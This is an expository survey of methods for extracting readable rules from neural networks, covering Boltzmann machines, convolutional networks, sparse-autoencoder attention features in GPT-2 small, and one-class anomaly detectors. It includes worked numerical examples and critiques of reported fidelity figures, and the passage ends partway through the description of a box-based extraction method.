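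A deep belief network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, each trained on the hidden values of the one below. In *Restricted Boltzmann Machine and Deep Belief Network*, Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021) write that Geoffrey Hinton and others began training deep networks this way in 2006. New activation functions and regularisation methods later made the stacking unnecessary.

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. An encoder turns the input into a hidden representation, a decoder reconstructs the input from that representation, and training reduces the difference between the input and its reconstruction. The hidden representation therefore has to keep the information the decoder needs to reconstruct the input.

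### From weights to a confidence rule

Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2018), in *Deep Logic Networks*, turn each hidden unit of a Boltzmann machine into a "confidence rule" like this one:

2.9 : h ↔ x₁ ∧ ¬x₂

Read as logic, it means that h is on if and only if x₁ is on and x₂ is off, and 2.9 is the confidence. This white-box method replaces every weight of the unit by c, −c or 0, where c is the confidence. An input with c appears in the rule as present, an input with −c appears as absent, and an input with 0 drops out. The aim is to stay as close as possible to the real weights by minimising

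Σ (wᵢ − c·sᵢ)², where each sᵢ is 1, −1 or 0.

For a fixed c, leaving out an input with weight w adds w² to the sum, and keeping it, with the sign that matches its weight, adds (|w| − c)². Keeping it adds less when |w| > c/2, so the algorithm keeps an input only if its weight is closer in size to c than to zero, and drops it in a tie. For a fixed set of kept inputs, the best c is the mean of their absolute weights. The algorithm starts with all the inputs and alternates between these two calculations until c stops changing.

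For the weights 3, −2.8 and 0.4, the first value of c is (3 + 2.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 2.07. Half of that is 1.03, so the algorithm drops the input with weight 0.4. The new c is (3 + 2.8) / 2 = 2.9, and both remaining weights are larger than half of that, 1.45, in absolute value, so the algorithm stops at the rule above. The squared differences add up to 0.18, compared with 4.19 if the rule had kept all three inputs.

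The procedure is fast, but it can stop before finding the best rule. With weights 3, 1 and 1, the first c is 1.67, and all three inputs pass the test because 1 is more than 0.83. The sum of squares is then 2.67, but a rule with only the first input and c = 3 would reduce it to 2.

### What the logical reading leaves out

Tran and d'Avila Garcez apply a rule by adding the values of the inputs it lists as present, subtracting the values of those it lists as absent, and multiplying the result by c, rather than by checking whether all its conditions hold. The values can be grey levels between 0 and 1, and a missing input counts as 0.5. For the rule 1.5 : h ↔ x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₃, if x₁ and x₃ are 1 and x₂ is missing, h gets 1.5 × (2 − 0.5) = 2.25.

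Applying a confidence rule means doing the network's own calculation with rounded weights. *Low-cost Representation for Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, by Tran and d'Avila Garcez, presents the reduction of weights to −1, 0 and 1 as a way to compress a network, and then translates the result into logic. Accuracy figures for confidence rules measure how well the compressed network works, not how well a person would predict a hidden unit by reading its rule as a conjunction.

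A rule can differ a great deal from the unit it describes because the extraction, as described, omits the biases. Suppose the earlier unit with weights 3 and −2.8 counts as on when its probability exceeds one half. With a bias of −1.5, it is on only if x₁ is on and x₂ is off, as the rule states. With a bias of 1.5, it is on if x₁ is on or x₂ is off, yet it gets the same confidence rule. Tran and d'Avila Garcez write that their method could easily include biases.

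A Boltzmann machine with suitable biases can represent logic exactly. For example, a hidden unit with weights of 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂ and a bias of −0.5 reaches its lowest energy, −0.5, only when x₁ is on, x₂ is off and the unit is on. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning and Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Tran and d'Avila Garcez, 2024) describes a system that can represent any formula of propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". Being able to turn any formula into a machine doesn't guarantee that a machine trained on data can be described by a short formula.

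### How much accuracy the rules lose

Tran and d'Avila Garcez's smallest test used the function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They trained a machine with ten hidden units on the four rows of XOR's truth table, using one visible unit for each input and one for the result. Nine of the ten extracted rules match a row of the table, such as 7.355 : h₈ ↔ x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃, where 7.355 is the rule's confidence. The tenth has a confidence of 0.158, far below the next lowest at 1.340. The machine treats the three variables alike, so a reader can use the rules to predict any of them from the other two. Rules from a classifier would predict only the variable it was trained to predict.

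They also used 106 DNA sequences of 57 nucleotides, half of them promoters, the stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene. They encoded the label as two additional visible units, and three hidden units were enough. One of the resulting rules is 1.042 : promoter ↔ h₁ ∧ h₃. Across five machines, each tested on ten sequences, the rules classified an average of 90% correctly.

In tests on images, one classifier was trained on a machine's hidden values and another on the confidences computed from its rules. With 500 hidden units, accuracy on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, was 98.55% with the hidden values and 98.53% with the rules. On a set of handwritten characters and a set of faces, using the rules lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. These results show that the rules preserve the information a classifier needs. They are weaker evidence of the rules'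 fidelity to the machine, because a classifier trained on the rules' output can learn to correct for their distortions.

Tran and d'Avila Garcez trained 155 deep belief networks on MNIST, each with 784 input pixels, hidden layers of 500 and 1,000 units, and ten labels. They extracted rules for every layer and classified each digit using only the rules. On average, the rules were 15.3% less accurate than the networks. If that figure is in percentage points, the rules disagreed with the networks on at least 15.3% of digits on average, so their average fidelity was at most 84.7%.

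A change to the training reduced the average gap between the network's performance and the rules' to 9.25%. The new procedure extracted rules after each pass through the data, measured their error on separate examples, and lowered the learning rate when that error rose. The network then settles on weights that produce good rules. However, a smaller gap can mean better rules or a worse network, and the average doesn't show which.

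d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, summarise this line of work by stating that extraction is fast and effective in the first layer of a deep belief network but loses accuracy in higher layers. That is plausible, since errors in one layer's rules feed into the next. But *Deep Logic Networks* has no accuracy figures layer by layer, and for images its results for single machines and for whole networks come from different tests. Part of the contrast may come from the retrained classifier. On the DNA data, where Tran and d'Avila Garcez compared both kinds of network with their rules in the same test, they report high fidelity for both. They attribute the larger loss on MNIST to its grey pixels, which vary more than the on-or-off inputs of the DNA data.

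Even a faithful set of rules would be too large to read in the MNIST version, where the top layer needs 10,000 rules, one for each pair of hidden unit and digit. Each of the 1,500 hidden units also has its own rule, and a rule in the first layer can list up to 784 pixels. The rules still retain something useful, since a new network that started from rules extracted after training on 1,000 images, and then trained on 19,000 others, did slightly better than one trained on all 20,000 from scratch.

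Fitting rules only to a network's inputs and outputs avoids accumulating errors from layer to layer. *Adaptive Structural Learning of Deep Belief Network for Medical Examination Data* (Kamada, Ichimura and Harada, 2018) fits a C4.5 decision tree to the predictions of a deep belief network trained with labels to predict cancer from medical records. The tree's rules can relate blood tests to predicted cancer, but they don't explain the hidden units.

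### M-of-N rules, one layer at a time

*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) uses M-of-N rules, which suit hidden units better than conjunctions do. An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of its N conditions hold. For example, "2 of {x₁, x₂, not x₃}" covers three different pairs of conditions. The choice of M accounts for the bias, so the two units with biases of −1.5 and 1.5 would get "2 of {x₁, not x₂}" and "1 of {x₁, not x₂}", respectively.

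Their method finds a rule for a hidden unit in four steps:

1. Turn the unit's value into a yes-or-no statement, "above the threshold", choosing the threshold that tells the most about the network's predicted label.
2. Turn each of the unit's inputs into a similar statement, choosing the threshold that tells the most about the unit. Negate the statement if the connecting weight is negative.
3. Sort the inputs by the size of their weights.
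4. For every N, take the N inputs with the largest weights, and test the rule for every M.

For a unit with 128 inputs, this means testing about 8,000 rules, although there are 2¹²⁸ ways to select inputs. The sorting is guaranteed to lead to the best rule only if the inputs vary independently, so the search may miss a better rule when they are correlated.

The search minimises E + βC. E is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree, so 1 − E is fidelity in the strict sense. C measures the rule's complexity, and β is the weight the user puts on simplicity. Writing the rule out as plain conjunctions takes M × (the number of ways to choose M from N) conditions. C is the logarithm of that number, divided by the logarithm's largest possible value for the given number of inputs.

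They illustrate this with a unit in the first layer of a network for Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The unit looks at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels:

| Rule | Conditions written out | Complexity C | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 2.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 12 | 0.14 | 4.3% |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 13% |

Odense and d'Avila Garcez print these errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but the numbers are almost certainly fractions, not percentages. They also print an error of 0.013% for the final layer of a network whose rules are 98.7% accurate in their table, and 98.7% accuracy is an error of 1.3%, or 0.013 as a fraction.

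The fidelity applies only to the yes-or-no version of the unit. In this example, the best threshold yields 0.015 bits of information about the network's label, out of about 3.3 bits for ten equally common labels. A rule can describe the threshold accurately and still give a reader very little information about what the unit contributes.

### Results by layer and type of network

The main experiment compares three MNIST networks, each with two convolutional layers (which apply small filters across the image), a dense layer of 128 units, and a final layer that outputs the digit. Two networks learned every layer from labels, one using ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums, and the other using tanh units, which squeeze every sum into the range from −1 to 1. In the third, an autoencoder learned every layer except the last without labels, and the last layer then learned from labels separately.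 Odense and d'Avila Garcez computed each layer's inputs with the network itself, so errors from lower layers do not accumulate.

In both networks that learned from labels, the dense layer was much harder to describe than the convolutional layers. Only the final layer had rules that were both accurate and short, with an average complexity of 0.087 and an error of 1.3%. The lowest achievable errors were about the same for ReLU and tanh, but the rules for the tanh network could be much simpler before accuracy fell. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that tanh leaves fewer inputs that matter only slightly, because its output levels off.

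The autoencoder's hidden layers were generally easier to describe. In what appears to be the second convolutional layer, its rules had an error of 6.1% at complexity 0.144, compared with 6.6% at 0.18 for the tanh network. For very short rules, the tanh network did better, with an error of 8.4% at 0.048 compared with 9.6% at 0.053 for the autoencoder. In the dense layer, the autoencoder's rules could be simplified to a complexity of about 0.08 before the error rose significantly.

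The autoencoder's final layer, however, had no accurate rules at any complexity. The paper's abstract counts the final layer of autoencoders among the highly explainable ones, but the detailed results should take precedence. Odense and d'Avila Garcez leave the cause open, but an autoencoder has to preserve the slant and thickness of a stroke as well as the identity of the digit, so each hidden unit is probably a weak clue to the digit.

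They repeated the test of the final layer on two more networks trained with labels, one for Fashion MNIST and one for Olivetti Faces, which has pictures of 40 people. The last column shows how often a rule that always answers "no" would be right, if the classes are equally common:

| Data set | Complexity, β = 0 | Fidelity, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0.1 | Fidelity, β = 0.1 | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
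| Olivetti Faces | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| MNIST | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% | 90% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% | 90% |

The rules clearly beat the constant answer, but by less than the raw percentages suggest. The complexities are logarithms, so small differences between them represent large differences in rule size. For MNIST, 0.06 corresponds to about 220 conditions when the rules are written out as conjunctions, and 0.7 corresponds to a 28-digit number of conditions. A small penalty therefore makes the rules far simpler and lowers fidelity by less than one point.

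This fidelity can fall sharply under distribution shift, when inputs differ from those used to fit the rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 images so that the MNIST network misclassified all of them, then replaced its final layer with the most complex M-of-N rules. The rules classified 376 of the images correctly. They see this as a possible defence against manipulated images, but it also means that the rules disagreed with the network on at least 37.6% of the altered images, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones.

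### Whether extraction is impossible in general

Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that rule extraction can explain some layers of a network but "may be impossible" as a general method for explaining its internal logic. The final layers of four networks trained with labels provide good evidence that it can explain some layers. The evidence against a general method comes from one network architecture, one digit data set and one form of rule.

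Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their M-of-N search with CORELS, a slower method that searches for optimal lists of if-then rules, and the results show that better rules can exist. In the first layer of a small network that rates cars, CORELS reached 93.4% fidelity, while the M-of-N search reached 90.3% at similar complexity. In the second layer, the figures were 99.05% and 98.4%. CORELS ran out of memory on a network for DNA promoters with only 25 hidden units, so it is unknown how much the M-of-N search misses on larger networks. The researchers acknowledge that a more thorough search might find simpler and more accurate rules.

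The dense layer is mathematically the simplest of the hidden layers. It has no activation function, so each unit is just a weighted sum of its inputs. An M-of-N rule describes such a sum badly when the weights differ, because it gives every listed input the same importance and reduces each one to yes or no. The experiment therefore shows that M-of-N rules do not suit this layer. It does not rule out a readable description in another form, although a sum of hundreds of terms would hardly be readable.

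### Concepts spread over many units

Odense and d'Avila Garcez attribute the difficulty to distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity across many units represents a concept. If each unit matches a concept on 60% of examples and the units err independently, a majority vote of three units is right 65% of the time, a vote of nine 73%, and a vote of 99 about 98%. The network can recognise the concept almost perfectly, but any rule short enough to read will often be wrong. This fits their observation that many inputs to the dense layer are too weak to include in a rule, yet together affect the result.

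A rule for a single unit is even harder to interpret because the unit usually helps represent several concepts. Suppose three units represent a cat as 1 1 0, a car as 1 0 1 and a tree as 0 1 1. The first unit is on for cats and cars, so an accurate rule for it would describe a category that has no name. Sharing units is efficient, since ten on-or-off units can form 1,024 patterns but could represent only ten concepts if each had its own unit. Training therefore does little to discourage sharing.

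Spreading a concept over many units makes rules long, which the complexity measure captures. When several concepts share a unit, its rule can be short and accurate but meaningless, and neither the error nor the complexity would reveal that. A rule in the final layer such as "the digit is a 7 if two of units 14, 53 and 90 are active" has the same weakness, because the reader must still find out what those units respond to. Odense and d'Avila Garcez propose using visual methods to do this. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have since applied to language models, are meant to separate the shared concepts before anyone writes rules.

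### Rules for how hidden states change

Watanabe and Inoue (2022), in *Learning State Transition Rules from Hidden Layers of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, extract rules that predict a hidden unit's value from the hidden units one frame earlier. They train a Boltzmann machine on videos, adding connections from each frame's hidden units to the next frame's. To get these rules, they fix the hidden values for one frame and repeatedly sample the next frame's visible and hidden values in turn. They use these samples to estimate how likely each hidden unit is to turn on.

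One video showed a single ball bouncing between four walls, in frames of 100 by 100 pixels. With ten hidden units, the most probable rule was this:

0.8732 :: h₃ at the next step ← h₀ ∧ h₁ ∧ h₂ ∧ h₆

If the four units on the right are on, h₃ comes on in the next frame with a probability of 87%. Watanabe and Inoue interpreted the units by projecting their weights back onto the image. Units 0, 2 and 6 seem to represent movement towards the lower right, and unit 3 is strongest in the lower right corner, so the rule roughly means that a ball heading for that corner arrives there. The projections make a rule about numbered units understandable, but a person has to judge what the blurry images show.

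The rules predicted one ball's path well for five or six steps, after which the predictions drifted away from it. Watanabe and Inoue suggest that errors accumulate because each transition is only probable. If each transition has an 87% chance of being right, five independent transitions would all be right only about half the time.

Ten hidden units were too few for the rules to follow the paths of three balls. With 100 units, the predictions improved and included bounces, but 100 on-or-off units have about 10³⁰ possible states, compared with 1,024 for ten. Watanabe and Inoue think that predicting the motion of several balls requires richer rules that can refer to each ball's position and direction and to collisions between balls.

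## Rules from attention features in a language model

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, was trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, so its training needed no labels. Like the networks in the previous section, it spreads concepts over many units, so a rule for a single unit may not describe a concept we can name. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) instead gives rules for patterns across many units. Its method is white-box because it computes the rules from the model's weights.

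### Features in place of units

GPT-2 small represents each token by 768 numbers, which its twelve layers update in turn. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these numbers, x, as a sum of features:

x ≈ f₁(x) · d₁ + f₂(x) · d₂ + f₃(x) · d₃ + …

Each feature has a fixed direction dⱼ, a list of 768 numbers, and a non-negative activation fⱼ(x) that varies from token to token. The network is an autoencoder whose hidden layer is much wider than its input. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, so only a few features are active for each token. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the standard set for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features at each layer, about 32 times the number of units.

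In the earlier example of a cat, a car and a tree that share three units, a sparse autoencoder could give each object its own feature. A cat would then activate one feature, although it activates two units. Training does not name the features, so someone still has to work out what each one responds to.

### What example texts leave out

The usual way to interpret a feature is to collect the texts that activate it most and summarise what they have in common, often with the help of another language model. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer that is active on "com" after "://", but the word "twitter" in the address suppresses it. The feature's strongest examples contain web addresses but no Twitter addresses, so a summary of them might describe the feature as "the end of a web address" and miss this exception.

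Summaries can also add conditions that the feature does not have. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on variants of "expected to". A language model's summary added that the phrase indicates anticipation of future events. One study participant therefore thought the feature would be inactive on a sentence that merely mentioned the phrase, but it was highly active.

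*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) points out that even an accurate summary of the texts that activate a feature is incomplete, because the texts show when the feature becomes active but not how it changes the model's computation. A feature may redirect attention in the next layer without matching any recognisable word.

### From the attention formula to pairs of tokens

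Attention is the part of the model that brings in information from earlier tokens. Each layer of GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads. For the current token xₜ, a head gives a score to every token xᵢ up to and including the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the tokens' contributions using those weights:

- sᵢ = (W_Q xₜ) · (W_K xᵢ)
- aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sₘ), where the sum runs over all tokens so far
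- y = Σ aᵢ W_V xᵢ

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned weights. W_Q xₜ is the query of the current token, W_K xᵢ is the key of an earlier one, and W_V xᵢ is its value. (GPT-2 also divides the scores by a constant, which does not affect the argument.)

The output y is a list of 64 numbers. Friedman and colleagues trained a further sparse autoencoder on the outputs of each head, with 2,048 features, and these output features are what their rules describe. An output feature with the direction u becomes active when y · u is high enough. To find out when that happens, they replace each x by its sum of features:

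- y · u = Σᵢ aᵢ Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) · V(k), where V(k) = (W_V dₖ) · u
- sᵢ = Σ_q Σₖ f_q(xₜ) · fₖ(xᵢ) · A(q, k), where A(q, k) = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K dₖ)

The value score V(k) measures how much the input feature k raises the output feature when the head attends to a token with that feature. The attention score A(q, k) measures how strongly a current token with feature q directs attention to a token with feature k. Both depend only on the model's weights and the feature directions, so one can compute them without running the model on any text.

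If the value score and attention score are both high for a pair of features k and q, a current token with q attends to an earlier token with k, which raises the output feature u. This is a skip-gram rule, written [k] … [q] → u, and any number of tokens can come between the two. For example, one output feature in the first layer has the rule [If] … [then], with a value score of 0.139 and an attention score of 0.132. It is active on "then" in text such as "If you want to take the risk, then".

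Treating each pair as a separate rule is an approximation. The formula for sᵢ adds up the pairs, but the weight aᵢ contains e^(sᵢ), so the effects of pairs at the same position multiply. The weight also depends on every other token in the text.

### How one token suppresses another

Suppose the current token is "com", and the score is 2 for "://" and 0 for three other tokens, including "com". Since e² is 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, "://" has a weight of 7.39 / (7.39 + 3) = 0.71. If "://" contributes 1 to the output feature before weighting and the other tokens contribute nothing, y · u is 0.71.

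If "twitter", which has a score of 3 and contributes −0.1, replaces one of the others, the denominator rises from 10.39 to 29.48, because e³ is 20.09. The weight of "://" falls to 0.25, "twitter" receives a weight of 0.68, and y · u drops to 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18. Most of the fall comes from the larger denominator, since y · u would be only 0.25 even if "twitter" contributed nothing.

These numbers are made up, but the scores in GPT-2 small follow the same pattern. For the web address feature, "://" has a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079. The token "twitter" has a higher attention score, 0.097, but a value score close to zero, −0.007. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, because the feature is fully active only if the distracting token is absent.

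The total attention weight on a token also depends on how often it occurs, which makes counting rules possible. Suppose a head attends equally to all tokens, and only the word "games" raises the output feature, with a contribution of 1. Then y · u is 0.1 if one token in ten is "games" and 0.3 if three are. A feature with a threshold of 0.25 would activate only if "games" occurred at least three times in ten tokens.

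This measures a share of the text, but a head can also count approximately. If the first token of the text has a very high score, it dominates the denominator, so each further occurrence of "games" adds about the same amount. If opening brackets contribute 1 and closing brackets −1, the same arrangement counts the brackets that are still open.

Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer that seems to count occurrences of the word "games". In four of their example texts, the word occurs four, three, two and two times, and the feature's highest activations are 0.79, 0.63, 0.58 and 0.51, respectively. But they found only a few such cases and give no method for extracting counting rules automatically. Their evidence for this feature is also a set of texts that activate it strongly, which is the kind of evidence they want rules to replace.

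### The extraction, step by step

For each output feature, the algorithm looks for the most important skip-gram rules:

1. Compute the value scores of all 24,576 input features and keep the 100 with the highest scores as keys.
2. For each key, keep the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. This leaves 10,000 pairs out of about 604 million.
3. Rank the pairs by importance.
4. Keep the highest-ranked pairs, up to a chosen number, and join them with "or".

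Friedman and colleagues tried two rankings. The weight-based ranking multiplies the attention score by the value score. The gradient-based ranking attaches a multiplier of 1 to each pair's attention score and calculates how much the output feature's activation would change if that multiplier changed slightly, averaged over a small set of training texts.

With fewer rules, the gradient-based ranking found more of the cases in which a feature was active, but it also produced more false positives. One likely reason for its better coverage is that large weights can belong to pairs that rarely occur. In the "If … then" example, the highest-scoring query for the key "Both" is the word fragment "én". The next two are apparently positions 69 and 81 in the text, although the test texts are only 64 tokens long.

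The predictions depend on whether, for some pair, the current token activates the query feature and that token or an earlier one activates the key feature. They leave out the denominator, so this test does not use absence or counting rules.

### How well the rules match the features

The test measures fidelity directly by comparing the rules' predictions with the model's feature activations. Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of the 144 heads. They searched 50,000 texts for the strongest activations of each feature, and added randomly chosen texts on which it was inactive. Their main text and appendix give different totals for the number of examples, but both leave 50 active and 50 inactive examples per feature for testing.

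Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the rules predict. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Half the examples are active, so a rule that always predicted "active" would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 67%. A good set of rules has to have an F1 score well above 67%.

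Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well, though they set no threshold for "well". Results improved as they added rules.

The balanced test makes the rules look more precise than they would be on ordinary text, where a given feature is usually inactive. Suppose a set of rules predicts 90% of a feature's activations and raises a false alarm on 5% of inactive tokens. Its precision on the test would be 95%. If the feature were active on one token in 1,000 in ordinary text, its precision there would be less than 2%, because inactive tokens would far outnumber active ones.

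The test also uses only the strongest activations, so it doesn't cover weaker ones. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive examples rarely resemble active ones. A random text is very unlikely to contain a Twitter address, for example, so a rule for web addresses could score almost perfectly without the exception for "twitter".

### Why later layers are harder

Fidelity was generally lower in higher layers, and the features there needed more rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the input features come from a sparse autoencoder that was not designed to describe attention.

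The rules also become harder to put into words. In the first layer, each input corresponds to a particular token, so a feature can be named after the tokens that activate it. In later layers, an input feature may already depend on several earlier tokens. Naming those tokens requires replacing the feature with the rules that produce it, which gives longer patterns such as [a] … [b] … [c] → d. Even these patterns would be incomplete, because the rules do not cover the feed-forward layers between the attention layers.

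Boggust and colleagues found a similar trend using a different method. They asked a language model to describe each feature using a small formal language, which has components for an exact string, the forms of a word, a category of meaning and a context. For example, a time followed by "p.m." is described as the category "time" followed by the exact string "p.m." They described 1,000 features per layer in GPT-2 small and in Gemma-2-2B, a newer and larger model from Google. In both models, descriptions of features in later layers had more components and used categories of meaning more often.

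These descriptions could help with naming the features in later layers. They were about as accurate as ordinary sentences, and their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods. In a study with 24 AI experts, participants understood 9 of 12 features as well or better with the formal descriptions. But this language cannot express "unless" or "at least three times". Its descriptions also come from ten strongly activating texts, so they would miss the exception for "twitter".

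### How common absence rules are

To look for absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took each output feature's strongest key-query pair and checked whether any other key gets more attention from the same query and has a negative value score. Most features had such a distractor, and the share was larger in higher layers. The first-layer share is given as over a fourth in the abstract but over a third in the introduction.

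This count shows where suppression could happen but not how often it does. With 24,576 candidates, some key is likely to meet both conditions by chance, and even a very slightly negative value score counts. The check can also miss real distractors, because a token with a value score of exactly zero can still take attention away from the key.

Text examples are better evidence. Between 5 and 25% of the examples that contained a feature's strongest pair also contained the distractor, and output features were less active in these examples on average. Friedman and colleagues also inserted copies of distractor words at the start of texts that activated first-layer features, and average activation fell further with each copy. They don't describe a comparison with neutral words, which would also take up some attention, so part of the fall may not depend on which word was inserted.

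### What the rules leave out

A hundred rules joined by "or" are easier to read than one rule with a hundred conditions, because each rule makes sense by itself. Many of the rules also repeat the same idea. One feature in the first layer has the keys "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" and queries such as "cruise", "accelerate" and "seat", which a reader could summarise as words about driving after a mention of a vehicle. But that summary is an interpretation, and it may include combinations the feature does not respond to. Describing all 2,048 output features of each of the 144 heads with 100 rules per feature would take about 29 million rules.

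The conclusion of every rule is also a numbered output feature. Friedman and colleagues illustrate their idea with a rule that "[Canadian city] … speaks" leads to "English", but their extraction does not produce the "English" part. Someone would have to work out what the output feature does, from example texts or in some other way.

Some attention patterns don't fit the rules. For example, a feature might be active whenever the previous token is an adjective. The head then attends to the token because of its position, but the value depends on whether the token is an adjective. The extraction can miss this pattern because it uses a single input feature as the key for both selecting the token and determining the value. It also can't describe a pair whose effect depends on distance, such as "If" and "then" attracting attention only when they are close together.

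Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct their input imperfectly. Friedman and colleagues leave the reconstruction error out of their formulas, so their rules cannot describe any effect it has on attention. The fidelity test does capture how this omission affects predictions of the output features, because it compares the rules with activations in the full model. But even rules that predicted every output feature perfectly would miss the part of the head's output that the second autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

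### Work on larger models

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and nobody appears to have applied the same extraction to a larger model, but several research groups have used parts of the approach. A method published in 2025 on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site, also explains attention through query and key features.

Liu and Deng read features from the weights of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. One of their calculations finds the output tokens that a feature makes more likely, which could supply a readable conclusion for a rule. In the two Gemma models they examined, on average only 24% and 26% of features pointed to a coherent group of tokens, so the method would leave most features without a readable conclusion. These percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose. Switching off a feature that met these cut-offs usually changed the score of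 its main token far more than switching off a comparable feature that did not meet them.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) describe whole attention heads with short Python programs. They gave a language model samples of a head's attention weights and asked it for a program that predicts the weights from the text alone. After one round of corrections, they had a program for each of the 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150. They then matched each head with the program that fitted it best, usually one written for another head.

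The fit score is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights at each position, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If the real weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the score is (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%. The main text reports average scores of 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B. However, the appendix reports 61% for GPT-2 small and 67% for TinyLlama-1.1B, and describes the fits for Llama-3B as generally moderate, so it is doubtful whether larger models are easier to describe.

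Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads with their programs, starting with the best fits. They could replace up to 30 or 40% of heads without much loss on question-answering tests, and they conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. That conclusion is too strong for two of the models, because many of those heads hardly mattered for the tests. Deleting the heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 small and a third in TinyLlama.

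The effect on next-token prediction is stronger evidence, because programs harmed prediction less than deletion did in GPT-2 small and Llama-3B at every level tested. But the programs predict only the attention weights, not what a head passes on from the tokens it attends to. The value scores in Friedman and colleagues' rules do describe this.

In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) extract if-then rules for single units in models of up to seven billion parameters. In their arithmetic task, a language model proposes conditions such as "first operand divisible by 3", and a rule learner uses them to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The method then replaces the activations of groups of units with baseline values, such as their averages, and narrows down the groups that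 change the model's answers until it finds the units responsible. For each of these units, it learns a rule that predicts the inputs on which replacing the unit's activation changes whether the answer is correct.

Across six combinations of model and task, Sovrano and colleagues found 1,749 influential units. For 399 of them (23%), the rule had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the actual changes on new examples, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. These rules show when the model depends on a unit, but not how it calculates the answer.

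## Rules from anomaly detectors

Anomaly detectors label an input as normal or anomalous, so rules extracted from them have a readable conclusion, unlike rules for GPT-2 small, which end in numbered features that someone still has to interpret. Security teams use these detectors to look for attacks that nobody has seen before. The rules' conditions are hard to find because the detectors learn from normal examples alone.

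### How a detector learns what is normal

An anomaly detector scores each input and flags those whose scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold. An autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, can serve as a detector if it is trained only on normal examples. It learns to reconstruct normal inputs well but usually does worse on unfamiliar ones, so its reconstruction error can be used as the score.

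Suppose two features range from 1 to 7 and are nearly equal in every training example. An autoencoder with one hidden number might store their average and use it to reconstruct both. It reproduces (4, 4) perfectly but turns (1, 7) into (4, 4), a squared error of 9 + 9 = 18. If the detector flags errors above 2, it flags (1, 7), although both values are ordinary on their own.

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the region where most of the training examples lie. It computes

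f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) − ρ

and flags x if the result is negative. The xᵢ are the support vectors, the training examples that determine the boundary, and training sets their weights αᵢ and the offset ρ. The kernel K measures similarity. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, e^(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones.

In an example with one feature, the support vectors are at 1 and 3, each with a weight of 0.5, γ is 0.1, and the threshold ρ is 0.835. An input at 2 has a summed similarity of 0.905, which is above ρ, so it counts as normal. An input at 5 reaches only 0.436, so the machine flags it. The user also sets ν, which limits the share of training examples that may fall outside the boundary. With ν = 0.1, that share is at most about 10%.

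### Why the rules describe the normal region

One can extract rules from a classifier by fitting a decision tree to its predictions. An anomaly detector, however, labels nearly all of its training examples normal, and if it flags none of them, the tree has a single leaf that labels every input normal. Random artificial inputs could provide the missing anomalies, but with dozens of features, locating the boundary between normal and anomalous inputs requires a great many of them.

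Extraction methods therefore usually describe the normal region and treat any input that satisfies no rule as an anomaly. Each rule is a box, with a lower and upper limit for each feature. One box is rarely enough, because it can include points that the detector flags. In the autoencoder example, a box around the training data runs from 1 to 7 on both features, so it contains (1, 7), which the detector flags.

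### Boxes around normal examples

Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins (2019), in *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability*, adapted a method for ordinary support vector machines to the one-class kind. Theirs is black-box extraction, and it works as follows:

1. Train the detector and separate the examples it accepts from those it flags.
2. Group the accepted examples with k-means and draw a box around each group.
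3. Turn every box that contains no flagged example into a rule.
4. Where a box does contain one, form smaller groups and draw new boxes, until all the boxes are clean or the algorithm reaches a set number of rounds.

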